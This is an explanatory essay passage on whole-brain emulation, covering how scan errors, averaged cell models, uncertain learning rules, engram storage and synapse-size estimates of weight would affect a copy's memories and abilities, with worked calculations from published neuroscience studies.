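Scanning errors might leave an adult brain that works badly, rather than turn it back into a child's. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg warns that flawed scans in early attempts might produce "brain-damaged emulations". Such a copy might follow a conversation but fail to recognise its own children.

Steven Byrnes's doubts about copying a brain without understanding it suggest a worse outcome, in which the copy does not work at all. Its activity might stop or turn into something like an epileptic seizure. Or it might run for a while but be unable to learn, so teaching could not restore what the scan had lost.

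### A copy with a brain injury

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, assume that emulation will eventually succeed and ask what simpler versions would lose. In one of their examples, manual checks of a fruit fly larva's brain map suggested that the map had missed some synapses. In a human copy, missing synapses could erase or distort memories. From the outside, this would look like retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury.

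They also expect small faults to add up. Hundreds of gene variants each affect intelligence by a tiny amount, and they think small simplifications in a model could likewise have a large combined effect. They suggest that low-fidelity copies might be prone to mental disorders, including some that don't exist in nature.

How closely a copy would resemble a patient with brain damage depends on where the errors are. A stroke destroys one area and leaves the rest intact. If technicians lost a few slices or preserved one block of tissue badly, the copy might have a similar injury and lose its speech, for example, but keep its sense of direction. Independent errors in the synaptic weights would affect every region at once, which is more like being drunk or having dementia. According to the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition, an upload might well be "effectively drunk or insane".

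The memo also points out that people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. This is good evidence that a copy could survive a local fault. It is weaker evidence that a copy could survive errors throughout the brain, because these patients rely on surviving tissue whose synapses all have their original strengths, and a copy with errors throughout would have no such tissue.

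Linssen and Koene would give the original a large set of tests before the scan, then compare the copy's results to find out what it had lost. The tests would cover planning, language, movement, personal memories and professional skills. The results should match, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. They see a case for testing the copy straight after the upload, before its new circumstances change its personality. Testing this early would reveal missing memories, but it could easily miss faulty learning rules, whose effects take longer to appear.

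### A cell that behaves like none of the cells measured

A copy could also go wrong in how its individual cells are modelled. A neuron's firing depends on its ion channels, pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. A scan made to map wiring shows little about these channels, so modellers would have to measure them in other cells of the same type and give the copy typical values, most obviously the averages.

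Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, found that building a model neuron from averaged measurements can fail even when every measurement is perfect. They built 2,000 model neurons that differed only in five randomly chosen conductances, which measure how easily current flows through each kind of channel. Of these neurons, 164 fired a single spike at the top of each slow rise in voltage. They then built one with the average conductances of those 164, and it fired three spikes on each rise.

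| Model neuron | Sodium conductance (mS/cm²) | Potassium conductance (mS/cm²) | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 2 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 3 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

(The potassium column shows only one of the model's three potassium conductances.)

A neuron needs enough potassium current to reset the membrane after its first spike and enough sodium current to start a second. Nearly all the one-spike neurons were short of one or the other. Averaging neurons high in sodium conductance with neurons high in potassium conductance gives a neuron with a fair amount of both, which can fire again. The researchers also tried 500 neurons with values within about one standard deviation of the average, and only 28 per cent were one-spike neurons.

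Real neurons vary enough for this to matter. When the same team measured the same identified neuron in 22 crabs, its potassium conductances differed three- to fourfold between animals. Saska and Nowotny (2016), in *Methods for building accurate models of individual neurons*, note that the problem affects any method that examines different channels in different cells. Such a method can't show which values occur together in the same cell.

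But averaging doesn't always fail. In the 2002 study, averaging neurons that fired two or more spikes gave the right number of spikes. Golowasch and colleagues recommend measuring several channels in the same cell. Emulators could then copy the full set of values from one real cell of each type. Similarly, when repairing a copy's innate circuits with data from other people, using a single donor might be safer than averaging many.

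Cell properties borrowed from other neurons might still not suit the original's synapses. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) searched for combinations of synaptic strengths and cell properties that would make a three-neuron model produce a normal rhythm, which they defined using recordings from 99 lobsters. They regard variation between animals as an essential feature of nervous systems and object to treating it as experimental noise. If a strong synapse in the original makes up for a cell that is hard to excite, a copy that pairs that synapse with a typical cell might fire too much, even with perfect synaptic strengths.

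### Why learning rules may be harder to copy than weights

A single image of a synapse gives some indication of its strength, but it can't show the rules by which that strength changes. To observe the changes directly, researchers would have to follow the same synapses for hours or days in an intact brain, at a resolution that only destructive methods now reach. They can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but those neurons don't receive the signals they would in a brain.

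The rules also depend on chemistry. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs all affect what people remember through proteins and genes inside cells. According to the 2026 memo, existing models of learning reproduce the results of particular laboratory experiments but have no inputs for these influences. Zanichelli and colleagues add that electron microscopy captures very little about receptor types or ion channels.

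Learning changes the wiring too. *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (2026) covers influences on rewiring including a neuron's activity, its shape, the animal's age and chemicals that diffuse between neighbouring synapses. Neuroscientists also don't know over what distances and times the different kinds of learning interact, as *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* (2025) points out.

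One of Byrnes's examples of what modellers might miss is how animals learn to avoid foods that make them sick. An animal learns to avoid a new taste if it feels sick a few hours after trying it, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or days later. Byrnes cites a 2015 experiment by Adaikkan and Rosenblum, who found two chemical changes in neurons of the insular cortex that begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One lasts about three hours and the other about eight. Signals of nausea presumably act on the neurons while they are in this altered state. Researchers who assumed that a neuron's response depended only on the last few seconds would see the same input produce different results and not know why.

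A human copy could manage without taste aversion, but Byrnes suspects that ordinary thinking depends on similar processes, since an idea seems easier to recall if you last used it three hours ago rather than yesterday. He remembers reading about a possible mechanism but could not find the paper, so this part of his argument is a guess.

His second example is a group of neurons that release the hormone oxytocin. While a baby suckles, they fire together every few minutes, and the resulting pulse of oxytocin makes the mother's milk flow. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng and others worked for decades to explain how the cells coordinate. Leng's 2008 model reproduced the pulses, but it needed unusual features, such as cells releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that usually receive signals. These researchers could reach the cells easily and knew exactly what behaviour to look for.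 Someone copying an unfamiliar circuit would have neither advantage. Still, the example shows that modellers can build such a system from its parts, though slowly.

Byrnes also mentions the roundworm *C. elegans*. The most advanced simulation of it can crawl, but the strengths of its neural connections are fixed. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital brains, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole worm in action. The worm is therefore good evidence against copying from wiring alone, but not against copying from a richer scan. Byrnes says he doesn't know the worm research well and notes that davidad, who has worked on uploading worms, remains hopeful about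 uploading humans.

### Learning that runs out of control

Programmers who don't know the learning rules can leave them out, which freezes the copy's weights. The 2026 memo suggests that such a copy might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but no longer. Programmers could instead use learning rules that are only roughly right, but this could do more harm than freezing the weights.

Most theories of memory include Hebbian learning, in which the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active together. The stronger connection then makes them more likely to be active together, which strengthens it again. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, compare this to the shriek of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Something has to hold it back. A simple example is Oja's rule, which gives the rate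 at which a weight *w* changes:

dw/dt = η(xy − wy²)

Here *x* and *y* are the firing rates of the sending and receiving neurons, and η sets the speed of learning. The term *xy* is the Hebbian part. The term *wy²* weakens the synapse and grows faster than *xy* as the receiving neuron becomes more active.

If *x* stays at 1 and *y* equals *w*, the weight settles at 1. If the weight rises to 1.1, the bracket becomes 1.1 − 1.331, or about −0.23, and the weight falls again. But suppose the cell reacts to an average of its past activity, and that average is still 0.5 when the weight reaches 1.1. The bracket is then 1.1 − (1.1 × 0.25), or about 0.83, so the weight keeps growing when it should shrink. If the average lags too far behind current activity, activity can swing up and down or grow without limit.

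*Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector* (Zenke, Hennequin and Gerstner, 2013) tested how much delay a larger network can tolerate. The researchers simulated 25,000 randomly connected neurons with a learning rule that matches data from the visual cortex. Each neuron also counteracted changes in its own activity, a process called homeostasis. The researchers varied how quickly this process responded and ran the network for up to 24 simulated hours. The network stayed stable only if homeostasis responded within seconds to minutes. Activity grew out of control in less than an hour when the response was too slow, and the neurons tended to stop firing when it was extremely fast.

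The homeostasis measured in real neurons usually takes hours or days. Zenke and Gerstner think the limit they calculated could be wrong by a factor of five or ten, but probably not by a hundred, so brains must also have faster stabilising processes. There are several candidates. In *Training and spontaneous reinforcement of neuronal assemblies by spike timing* (2016), a learning network stayed stable when its inhibitory synapses could adjust, but its neurons began firing in extreme synchrony when those synapses were fixed. *Presynaptic inhibition rapidly stabilises recurrent excitation in the face of plasticity* proposes another mechanism, in which inhibition acts on the sending side of the synapse.

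These simulated networks show that a learning rule can fit laboratory data well and still make a network unusable. A copy that lacked the right stabiliser might talk sensibly when first switched on and have a seizure within an hour. None of the networks held a person's memories, so they can't show how much of those memories would survive in a copy.

### Could the copy stabilise itself?

The natural reply is that living brains keep themselves stable, and that a copy with the same processes could too. Good evidence supports part of this. Zenke and Gerstner describe an experiment on neurons in a dish that normally fire about five times a second. When a change in chemical conditions disturbed their firing, they returned to their usual rate within a day. Neurons do this partly by multiplying all their incoming weights by the same number, such as 0.78. *The interplay between homeostatic synaptic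 scaling and homeostatic structural plasticity* cites studies of living rodents in which activity in the visual cortex and hippocampus also returned to normal within days of a disturbance.

This is much like recalibration, except that the cells do it themselves. It can't undo independent errors either. Suppose two synapses have weights of 10 and 5 in the original, but 10 and 8 in the copy. Multiplying the copy's weights by 0.78 gives 7.8 and 6.24. The cell may now fire at the right rate, but the second synapse is still too strong compared with the first.

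Normal activity doesn't guarantee normal function either. *A simple spontaneously active Hebbian learning model* (2007) argues that normal firing rates aren't enough, and that a network also needs to keep its overall connectivity within a range that suits learning. Living tissue restores some features of its activity more reliably than others. In *Homeostatic Regulation of Spike Rate within Bursts in Two Distinct Preparations* (2024), Lakhani, Gonzalez-Islas and colleagues blocked the neurotransmitter GABA in cultures of mouse cortex and in the spinal cords of chick embryos. The networks maintained the rate of spikes within each burst, but the length and frequency of the bursts varied considerably.

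Homeostasis can also change how a model cell fires. *Gating of homeostatic regulation of intrinsic excitability produces cryptic long-term storage* describes a simulated neuron that adjusts its own conductances to reach a target level of activity. From one set of random starting values, the neuron seemed to have reached the target after five minutes. But its conductances kept drifting, and by minute 50 it was firing steadily in a different pattern. Some other starting values made the conductances grow out of control. A copy's errors would give every cell slightly wrong starting values, and homeostasis could make those errors worse unless modellers had reproduced that process accurately.

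Emulations would probably have to reproduce several processes together. In *Metastable dynamics emerge from local excitatory–inhibitory homeostasis in the cortex at rest*, researchers damaged a simulated cortex and let it reorganise. It regained its earlier dynamics when it could adjust its excitatory synapses, its inhibitory synapses and the excitability of its cells. Versions with fewer of these mechanisms either failed to recover or did not show the deficits that real strokes cause.

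Engineers would have some options that doctors don't. They could stop a simulation in the middle of a seizure, change a setting and restart from a saved state. They could also add artificial controls, such as readjusting every cell's total input each second, as many models already do. They could therefore quite likely prevent silence and seizures. It is much less certain that a copy under such controls would learn as a person does, and stable activity alone would not bring back a forgotten language.

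### Rules that are shared, or only slightly wrong

Another reply is that neuroscientists could work out the learning rules once and use them in every copy. Genetics gives this some support. Byrnes, though pessimistic, reasons that about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to build the whole body, so the brain probably has at most a few thousand distinct functional components to understand.

Nobody knows how much work it would take to discover the rules. The 2026 memo describes a huge hypothetical set of experiments, each recording how one type of neuron, in a particular state, changes after a particular input. It estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but doesn't estimate how many would be enough. Every batch of neurons would also need one to three months to mature. The rules may differ from person to person, because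 small genetic differences affect how people think. If so, researchers might have to repeat some experiments with neurons from different people, or calculate each person's rules from their genes, which no one can yet do.

The remaining reply is that a copy's rules could be slightly wrong without being disastrous. Antidepressants change how people process emotions, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, yet people who take these drugs are still recognisably themselves. The memo suggests that a copy with slightly wrong rules would be like someone who had taken a drug for years, with some changes in learning, emotions and personality.

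This is plausible for small errors, but according to the same memo, wrong rules might push a copy into states that no living brain can enter. A drug acts on a brain whose other stabilising processes still work, whereas a copy might have errors in those as well. Even a mild fault could be serious if it affected memory. A patient can stop taking a sedative that makes new information hard to retain, but a copy whose learning rules had the same effect would stay that way until someone found the mistake. Until then, it would struggle to relearn anything the scan had lost.

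## Whether a scan would capture what learning stored

How much of the original's learning a copy would keep depends on where the brain stores it and how accurately a scan can read it. Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. Most think it is a lasting change in the brain's structure, but they disagree about which change.

### Wiring, strengths or molecules

Learning might store a memory in the pattern of connections between neurons (the wiring account) or in the strengths of those connections, called synaptic weights (the strength account). *What is memory?* (Poo, 2016) traces the strength account to the psychologist Donald Hebb. In 1949, he suggested that what is now called Hebbian learning links neurons into a "cell assembly" that holds what the animal perceived.

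The psychologist C. R. Gallistel rejects both accounts. He argues that animals have to store numbers, such as how far an ant has walked from its nest, and use them later in calculations. He doubts that synapses can hold numbers in a usable form and suggests that molecules inside neurons, perhaps RNA, hold them instead. This is a minority view. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) write in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* that the great majority of studies support a role for synapses, though conclusive proof is still missing.

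The three accounts lead to different predictions about a copy. The table assumes a scan that records the wiring correctly but none of the molecules inside the cells.

| Where the memory is | Copy with wrong weights | Copy with accurate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Has the memory but may be unable to recall it | Has the memory and can recall it |
| How strongly they connect | Loses more of the memory as the errors grow | Has the memory and can recall it |
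| Molecules inside the cells | Lacks the memory | Lacks the memory |

If Gallistel is right, a copy could reproduce every synapse accurately and still remember nothing. Under the wiring account, a copy that failed every memory test on its first day could still have nearly everything the original knew. It may also be that different kinds of memory are stored in different ways, or that the same memory is stored in several ways at once.

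### Bringing back a lost memory with light

The best evidence for the wiring account comes from mice with amnesia. A mouse given an electric shock in a particular box usually freezes when it returns there. Ryan and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, trained mice this way and labelled the neurons in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, that were active during training. In some mice the label was a protein that makes a neuron fire when light shines on it. Right after training, some mice received a drug that stops cells from making new proteins, which the brain needs to make a memory last. The others received salt water.

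A day later, the drugged mice froze much less than the undrugged mice in the box where they had been shocked. In the undrugged mice, the labelled cells had stronger incoming synapses and more dendritic spines (the small knobs on which most excitatory synapses sit) than neighbouring cells. The labelled cells in the drugged mice showed neither difference.

The researchers then put the mice in a different box and switched on the light, where both groups froze equally. The next day, back in the original box without the light, the drugged mice still had amnesia. In other experiments, light brought back the memory eight days after training, and also did so when it targeted labelled cells in other parts of the brain.

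The light was not frightening in itself. Mice that had visited the box without getting a shock did not freeze when the light came on. Mice whose hippocampus the researchers had partly silenced during the training did not freeze either, presumably because the silencing had prevented them from forming the memory.

In both groups, labelled cells in the dentate gyrus connected more often to labelled cells in CA3, the next stage of the hippocampus, than to unlabelled ones, so the drug had left this pattern unchanged. Ryan and colleagues therefore propose that the pattern of connections stores the memory, while stronger synapses help the animal retrieve it. In a plain-language account, *Where is the engram*, Ryan suggests that many patients with Alzheimer's disease, strokes or head injuries may still have the memories they seem to have lost.

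This is encouraging for a copy with wrong weights, but less so than it first appears. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*, a 2017 review, interprets the experiment as showing that recall doesn't require strengthened synapses if researchers can activate the right cells with light. The researchers could identify those cells by their label. Engineers with a scan of a human brain would have no such labels, so they wouldn't know which of its billions of neurons to stimulate for the French word for "spoon". Freezing is also a very simple response, and it doesn't show how much of the original experience the animal recalled.

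The drug also did less damage than a bad scan would. It stopped some synapses from strengthening after one event but left the mouse's older weights alone. When the light came on, the signal could therefore travel along intact pathways from the hippocampus to the circuits that make a mouse freeze. In a copy with errors throughout the brain, those pathways would have wrong weights too.

### What the newest maps of memory show

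If wiring stores memories, neurons that took part in learning the same thing ought to have distinctive connections. In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for such connections. They labelled neurons that were active while mice learned, then used an electron microscope to reconstruct part of the pathway from one region of the hippocampus, CA3, to the next, CA1. The labelled CA3 cells had gained connections through swellings on their axons that touch several dendrites at once, whether or not the receiving cells had also been active. The labelled cells showed no strong preference for connecting to one another.

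Other researchers found something different in the same pathway. *GRASPing experience-dependent protein expression signatures enriched for hippocampal engram cell synapses*, a 2026 study, cites imaging of live mice in which neurons that later joined the same engram already tended to share synapses before training. Learning then altered those synapses and added new ones. The two groups labelled their cells by different methods, which may explain part of the disagreement.

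The swellings are also in doubt. Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1*, found fewer of the complex ones after fear training. The same group had earlier found that young mice store this kind of memory by strengthening synapses in CA1, and old mice by attracting additional inputs to their spines. If people are similar, how well a scan captures a memory might depend on whether it was formed in childhood or old age.

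Connections between neurons can also strengthen without any one synapse growing stronger. In *Early changes in the properties of CA3 engram cells* (2025), neurons that had been active during learning received more input a few hours later, but their response to each packet of transmitter was no larger on average. The most likely reason is that they had more synapses, though the researchers couldn't tell whether those synapses were new or had existed before learning.

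No one in these studies worked out what a mouse had learned by looking at its synapses. Uytiepo and colleagues could find the engram because they had labelled its cells in advance. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, discussed their paper in May 2025 as part of a challenge to decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. Until someone does this, we can't be sure such a map contains enough information.

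### What neuroscientists expect

In 2016, several leading memory researchers claimed "a clear consensus" that specific groups of synapses store memories. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists to check this claim. Of these, 33 had published on engrams or related topics, and 279 had presented work at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

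Seventy per cent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, not in molecular detail. This counts against Gallistel's account but doesn't favour either of the other two, because the question combined them.

The respondents were less confident that anyone could use this information. Only 46 per cent agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a whole brain, even one that included its molecules, while 32 per cent disagreed. The survey also asked for probabilities, assuming that technicians had preserved an animal's brain perfectly.

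| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Would the brain contain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | 41% |
| Could an emulation reproduce the animal's long-term memory, using recordings of activity only from other members of its species? | 40% |
| Could it do so with recordings from the same animal? | 62% |

Many respondents gave answers near 75 per cent and many others near 10 per cent, so few neuroscientists may hold a view close to the first median of 40 per cent. The median rose to 62 per cent when the emulation could also draw on recordings from the living brain, which suggests that respondents expect structure alone to leave out something about the individual. Current technology cannot make such recordings, which would have to be taken while the person was still alive.

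The exact figures don't deserve much weight. Only 12 per cent of the engram researchers and 7 per cent of the others replied. Kendziorra works for a foundation that supports brain preservation, although the invitation described the survey only as one about memory. The engram researchers' median answer to the first question in the table was 30 per cent, against 50 per cent for the others, but so few of them replied that the difference could be due to chance. In their comments, some people who agreed that synapses store memories called their own answers "wild speculation". The survey didn't distinguish between skills and memories of events.

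Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues mention that when mature hippocampal neurons get cold, their dendritic spines disappear, and when the neurons warm up, the spines come back in the same places. Something other than the spines must therefore store their locations, which is a reason to doubt that memories can be read from the shapes of synapses alone.

### Mandelbaum's case against copying the wiring

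The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* (2022) that a connectome leaves out too much to reproduce a mind. It omits serotonin, dopamine, histamine and many other neuromodulators, as well as hormones from the adrenal glands and sex organs. These substances can switch a whole circuit on or off or change its rhythm, and in the roundworm they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make a person sleepy, calm or excited within minutes, probably without altering any connections, so two brains with identical wiring can differ psychologically.

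Mandelbaum thinks this leaves supporters of emulation with two unattractive options. They can say that the brain's chemistry matters because of what it does, so a computer could reproduce it, but then a scan would have to record far more than the wiring, perhaps down to individual molecules, and emulation would no longer be a shortcut. Or they can accept that consciousness requires the biological material itself, so no computer copy would be conscious.

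He adds that the second option would threaten the copy's abilities as well as its experience. An agent has to want something before it will do anything, and wanting seems to involve feeling, so a copy without feelings might have no desires. Many philosophers think beliefs need desires to act on, so it might have no beliefs either. It would then only calculate, and nobody would know how to motivate it.

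His first point is right about copies made from wiring alone, but Sandberg and Bostrom proposed copying more than the wiring. The point also has little to do with learning, since people on drugs that change their brain chemistry keep what they have learned. A copy with the wrong level of serotonin might be listless or frantic and do badly in every test, but recalibration might correct this shared error.

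The argument about motivation is harder to accept. If an emulation reproduces everything in the original's brain that caused her to make breakfast, the same signals will reach its simulated muscles, and it will make breakfast too, whether or not it feels hungry. Mandelbaum could reply that making breakfast without feeling anything is not really acting on a desire, and that may be true, but the emulation would still be able to cook.

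### Reading a synapse's strength from its size

If weights matter, the copy's accuracy depends on how well modellers can estimate them from images. The main clue is the size of a dark patch that electron microscopes show on the receiving side of a synapse, where its receptors are. Stronger synapses tend to have larger patches.

Holler, Köstinger and colleagues (2021), in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, compared the size and strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex. They made one neuron fire, recorded the voltage change in a connected neuron, then found the synapses between the same two cells under an electron microscope. Synapse strength increased in proportion to size.

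Schuhknecht, a member of the team, describes the work in his PhD thesis. The researchers recorded from 59 connected pairs of neurons, but only ten pairs, with 16 synapses in total, met their standards for both the recording and the anatomy. The total area of a connection's synapses had a correlation of 0.73 with its strength, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so size accounts for about half of the variation in strength.

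It isn't clear what accounts for the rest. A synapse releases transmitter in packets from release sites, and each site releases a packet only some of the time. Textbooks used to describe each synapse as having a single release site, but Holler and colleagues found an average of at least 2.7. According to the University of Zurich's UZH News, this lets synapses regulate their strength more dynamically than neuroscientists had thought. In Schuhknecht's data, larger synapses were more likely to release transmitter (a correlation of 0.62), but they did not have significantly more release sites.

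Studies of another layer of the cortex disagree about what determines the strength of a connection. *Multiquantal release underlies the distribution of synaptic efficacies in the neocortex* (2009) found that strength depended on the number of release sites and not on how likely they were to release transmitter. An earlier study, which *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* describes, measured a twentyfold range of strengths and attributed it mainly to the likelihood of release. Modellers therefore can't simply look for the right feature in an image.

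Fruit fly modellers usually rely on synapse counts instead, but *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila* (2022) notes that two connections with the same count can differ in strength.

### How many sizes a synapse can have

Measuring the size itself is much easier. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) wanted to know how precisely the brain sets the size of a synapse. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, they measured 287 dendritic spines in a tiny block of rat hippocampus, with a typical error of about one per cent.

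One axon sometimes forms two synapses on the same dendrite, which provides a natural experiment. Both synapses have received the same signals and belong to the same receiving cell, so learning should have made them equally large. Any difference in size shows how imprecise the process is. In 17 such pairs, the sizes of the two spine heads typically varied by only 8.3 per cent around their average. Pairs on different dendrites, which had different histories, varied by 39 per cent.

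The largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. To find how many distinguishable sizes fit into that range, Bartol and colleagues used this formula, where *CV* is the variation within a pair and *z* sets how reliably an observer must tell neighbouring sizes apart:

N = log(60) / log(1 + 2 × CV × z)

With *CV* = 0.083 and *z* ≈ 1.015, *N* is about 26. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes log₂(26), or about 4.7 bits.

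Later estimates are lower. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the rat data with a different method, using ten pairs and a variation of 12 per cent. They found 24 sizes and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines* (2023), which covers several species and brain regions, gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits, or roughly four to ten sizes. All these figures fit the "few" bits per synapse that Zador allowed when he compared the brain with the genome.

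The 4.7 bits that a microscope can read from each synapse describe its size, but an emulation must reproduce its strength. If the logarithms of size and strength follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r*, size provides −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits of information about strength. For a correlation of 0.73, that is about half a bit, which is not enough to tell reliably whether a connection is stronger or weaker than average.

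### What size leaves out

Several things that affect a synapse's influence are missing from an ordinary electron microscope image, or show up only indirectly:

- **Release probability.** Branco, Marra and Staras (2010), in *Examining size–strength relationships at hippocampal synapses*, note that this is hard to measure directly at single synapses. Their own method needs living neurons and fluorescent dye, so nobody could use it on a brain after fixation. Errors would vary from synapse to synapse.
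- **Receptor type.** The dark patch doesn't show which receptors it contains, so a silent synapse can pass for a working one.
- **Electrical synapses.** Some neurons pass current directly to each other through tiny channels. Connectomes usually leave these out, so a copy might lack the connections altogether.
- **Neuromodulators.** Their levels are missing too, and the resulting errors would be shared.

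Expansion microscopy could fill some of these gaps. Technicians infuse the tissue with a gel that swells and spreads the tissue out until an ordinary light microscope can distinguish individual synapses. As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, the tissue keeps its molecular labels, which can identify a synapse's transmitter and receptors. Labels for the proteins that form electrical synapses could reveal those synapses too. A related technique gives each neuron its own combination of proteins as a barcode, so software can match fragments of the same cell and make fewer errors in tracing the wiring.

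Labels would probably help most with errors that depend on the type of synapse. They would help less with release probability, since a protein's presence doesn't show how it was behaving before the tissue was fixed. No one can yet say how much more accurate labels would make the weights. To find out, researchers would have to label synapses whose strength they had already measured, and they have very few such measurements.

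### How large the weight error would be

Across 48 connections in mouse cortex, Schuhknecht found an average strength of 0.60 millivolts, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The strengths followed a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute to neuronal spike output* (2023) describes the same pattern across the cortex, with many weak connections and a few strong ones.

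From these figures, the standard deviation of the logarithms, σ, is about 0.71. A modeller who ignored size and gave every connection the typical strength would therefore be wrong by a factor of about two, since e^0.71 ≈ 2.0. If the modeller also used size, the remaining error would be:

σ × √(1 − r²) = 0.71 × √(1 − 0.73²) ≈ 0.49

Since e^0.49 ≈ 1.6, about two-thirds of the estimates would be within a factor of 1.6 of the true strength. For example, if the scan put a connection at 0.5 millivolts, its strength in the original brain was probably between 0.3 and 0.8 millivolts.

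| Correlation between what the scan measures and strength | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 0 (no information) | Factor of 2.0 |
| 0.73 (synapse size) | Factor of 1.6 |
| 0.90 | Factor of 1.4 |
| 0.99 | Factor of 1.1 |

Even after recalibration had removed the shared errors, a good present-day scan would thus leave a typical error of about 50 per cent in each connection's weight, mostly independent from one connection to the next. A very strong connection would almost never come out weaker in the copy than one a twentieth as strong. But if one connection was a third stronger than another in the original, the copy would reverse their order more than a third of the time.

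This is well above the brain's own imprecision, which Sandberg and Bostrom suggested as a standard. The brain seems to set the sizes of synapses to within about 10 per cent. Individual signals vary more, by about 30 per cent if calculated from the average values in Schuhknecht's thesis, but this variation averages out over many signals, whereas an error in a synapse's weight does not.

The estimate is very uncertain. With only ten connections, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.93, which would mean a typical error between a factor of 2.0 and a factor of 1.3. Some of the apparent error may come from the recordings, in which case 50 per cent is too high. But the ten pairs all came from one type of neuron in one region of the mouse cortex, and their connections were stronger than average. Size may predict strength less well in other types of neuron. The calculation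 also leaves out missed synapses, silent synapses and mistakes in tracing the wiring. For human synapses in general, an error between 30 and 100 per cent would be unsurprising.

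## How much error learned abilities can survive

A neuron adds up its inputs before it fires, so errors of 30 per cent or more in individual synaptic weights might largely cancel out. How far they cancel depends on whether the inputs push the neuron in the same direction and whether the errors are independent.

### Adding up a thousand wrong weights

Suppose a neuron has *N* inputs, and each contributes its weight *w* times the activity *x* of the sending cell. In the copy, every weight has an independent relative error with a standard deviation of *s*, so about two-thirds of the weights are within *s* of their true values. The neuron's total input, and the typical error in it, are:

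total = Σ wx

typical error = s × √(Σ (wx)²)

If 1,000 inputs each contribute one unit, the total is 1,000 units. With *s* at 30 per cent, the low end of the range for human synapses, the typical error is 0.3 × √1,000, or about 9.5 units, which is about 1 per cent of the total. When equal inputs all push the same way, the relative error is s/√N, so it shrinks as the number of inputs, N, grows.

Now suppose that 516 of the inputs excite the neuron and 484 inhibit it. They nearly cancel, leaving a total of 32 units. The errors don't cancel in the same way, because a mistake in an inhibitory weight adds as much uncertainty as a mistake in an excitatory one. The typical error is still 9.5 units, which is now 30 per cent of the total. With 505 excitatory and 495 inhibitory inputs, the error would be 95 per cent of the total. Cortical neurons seem to be closer to this balanced case, since they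 receive strong excitation and inhibition that largely offset each other.

Shared errors don't average out in either case. If every weight is 30 per cent too strong, the total is 30 per cent too large. If only the excitatory weights are 30 per cent too strong, the balanced neuron receives 516 × 1.3 − 484, or about 187 units, nearly six times the correct total.

| Inputs | Correct total | Independent 30% errors | All weights 30% too strong | Excitatory weights 30% too strong |
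|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 excitatory | 1,000 | ±1% | +30% | +30% |
| 516 excitatory, 484 inhibitory | 32 | ±30% | +30% | +480% |

One gain for the excitatory synapses would correct even the largest error in the table, but not the independent errors.

Errors average out less well across real synapses than across equally strong ones, because a few strong inputs dominate. With the spread of strengths that Schuhknecht measured in mouse cortex, errors across 1,000 inputs average out about as well as they would across 600 equal ones. If only 50 of the 1,000 are active at a given moment, they are equivalent to about 30 equal inputs. The typical error is then between 5 and 6 per cent, even when all the active inputs act in the same direction.

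Whether an error in the total matters depends on how the neuron uses the total. Suppose the balanced neuron fires whenever its total is above zero. If the correct total is 32 units, independent errors will rarely stop it from firing unless they are very large.

| Typical error in each weight | Chance that the neuron wrongly stays silent |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 16% |

Abilities that consist of choosing between alternatives have a margin of this kind. A copy looking for the French word for "spoon" could get its totals quite badly wrong and still choose the right word. It would tend to fail first on the words the original knew least well. But small risks add up over a long task. If a task has 50 steps that must all be right, and each goes wrong 2 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds only 36 per cent of the time.

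### The fly's compass

A circuit that has to hold an exact quantity has no such margin. One example is the circuit that tracks which way a fruit fly is facing. Its neurons act like points on a ring, and a "bump" of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns. The bump persists in darkness, when the fly can't see landmarks, because the active neurons keep one another firing while inhibitory cells silence the rest.

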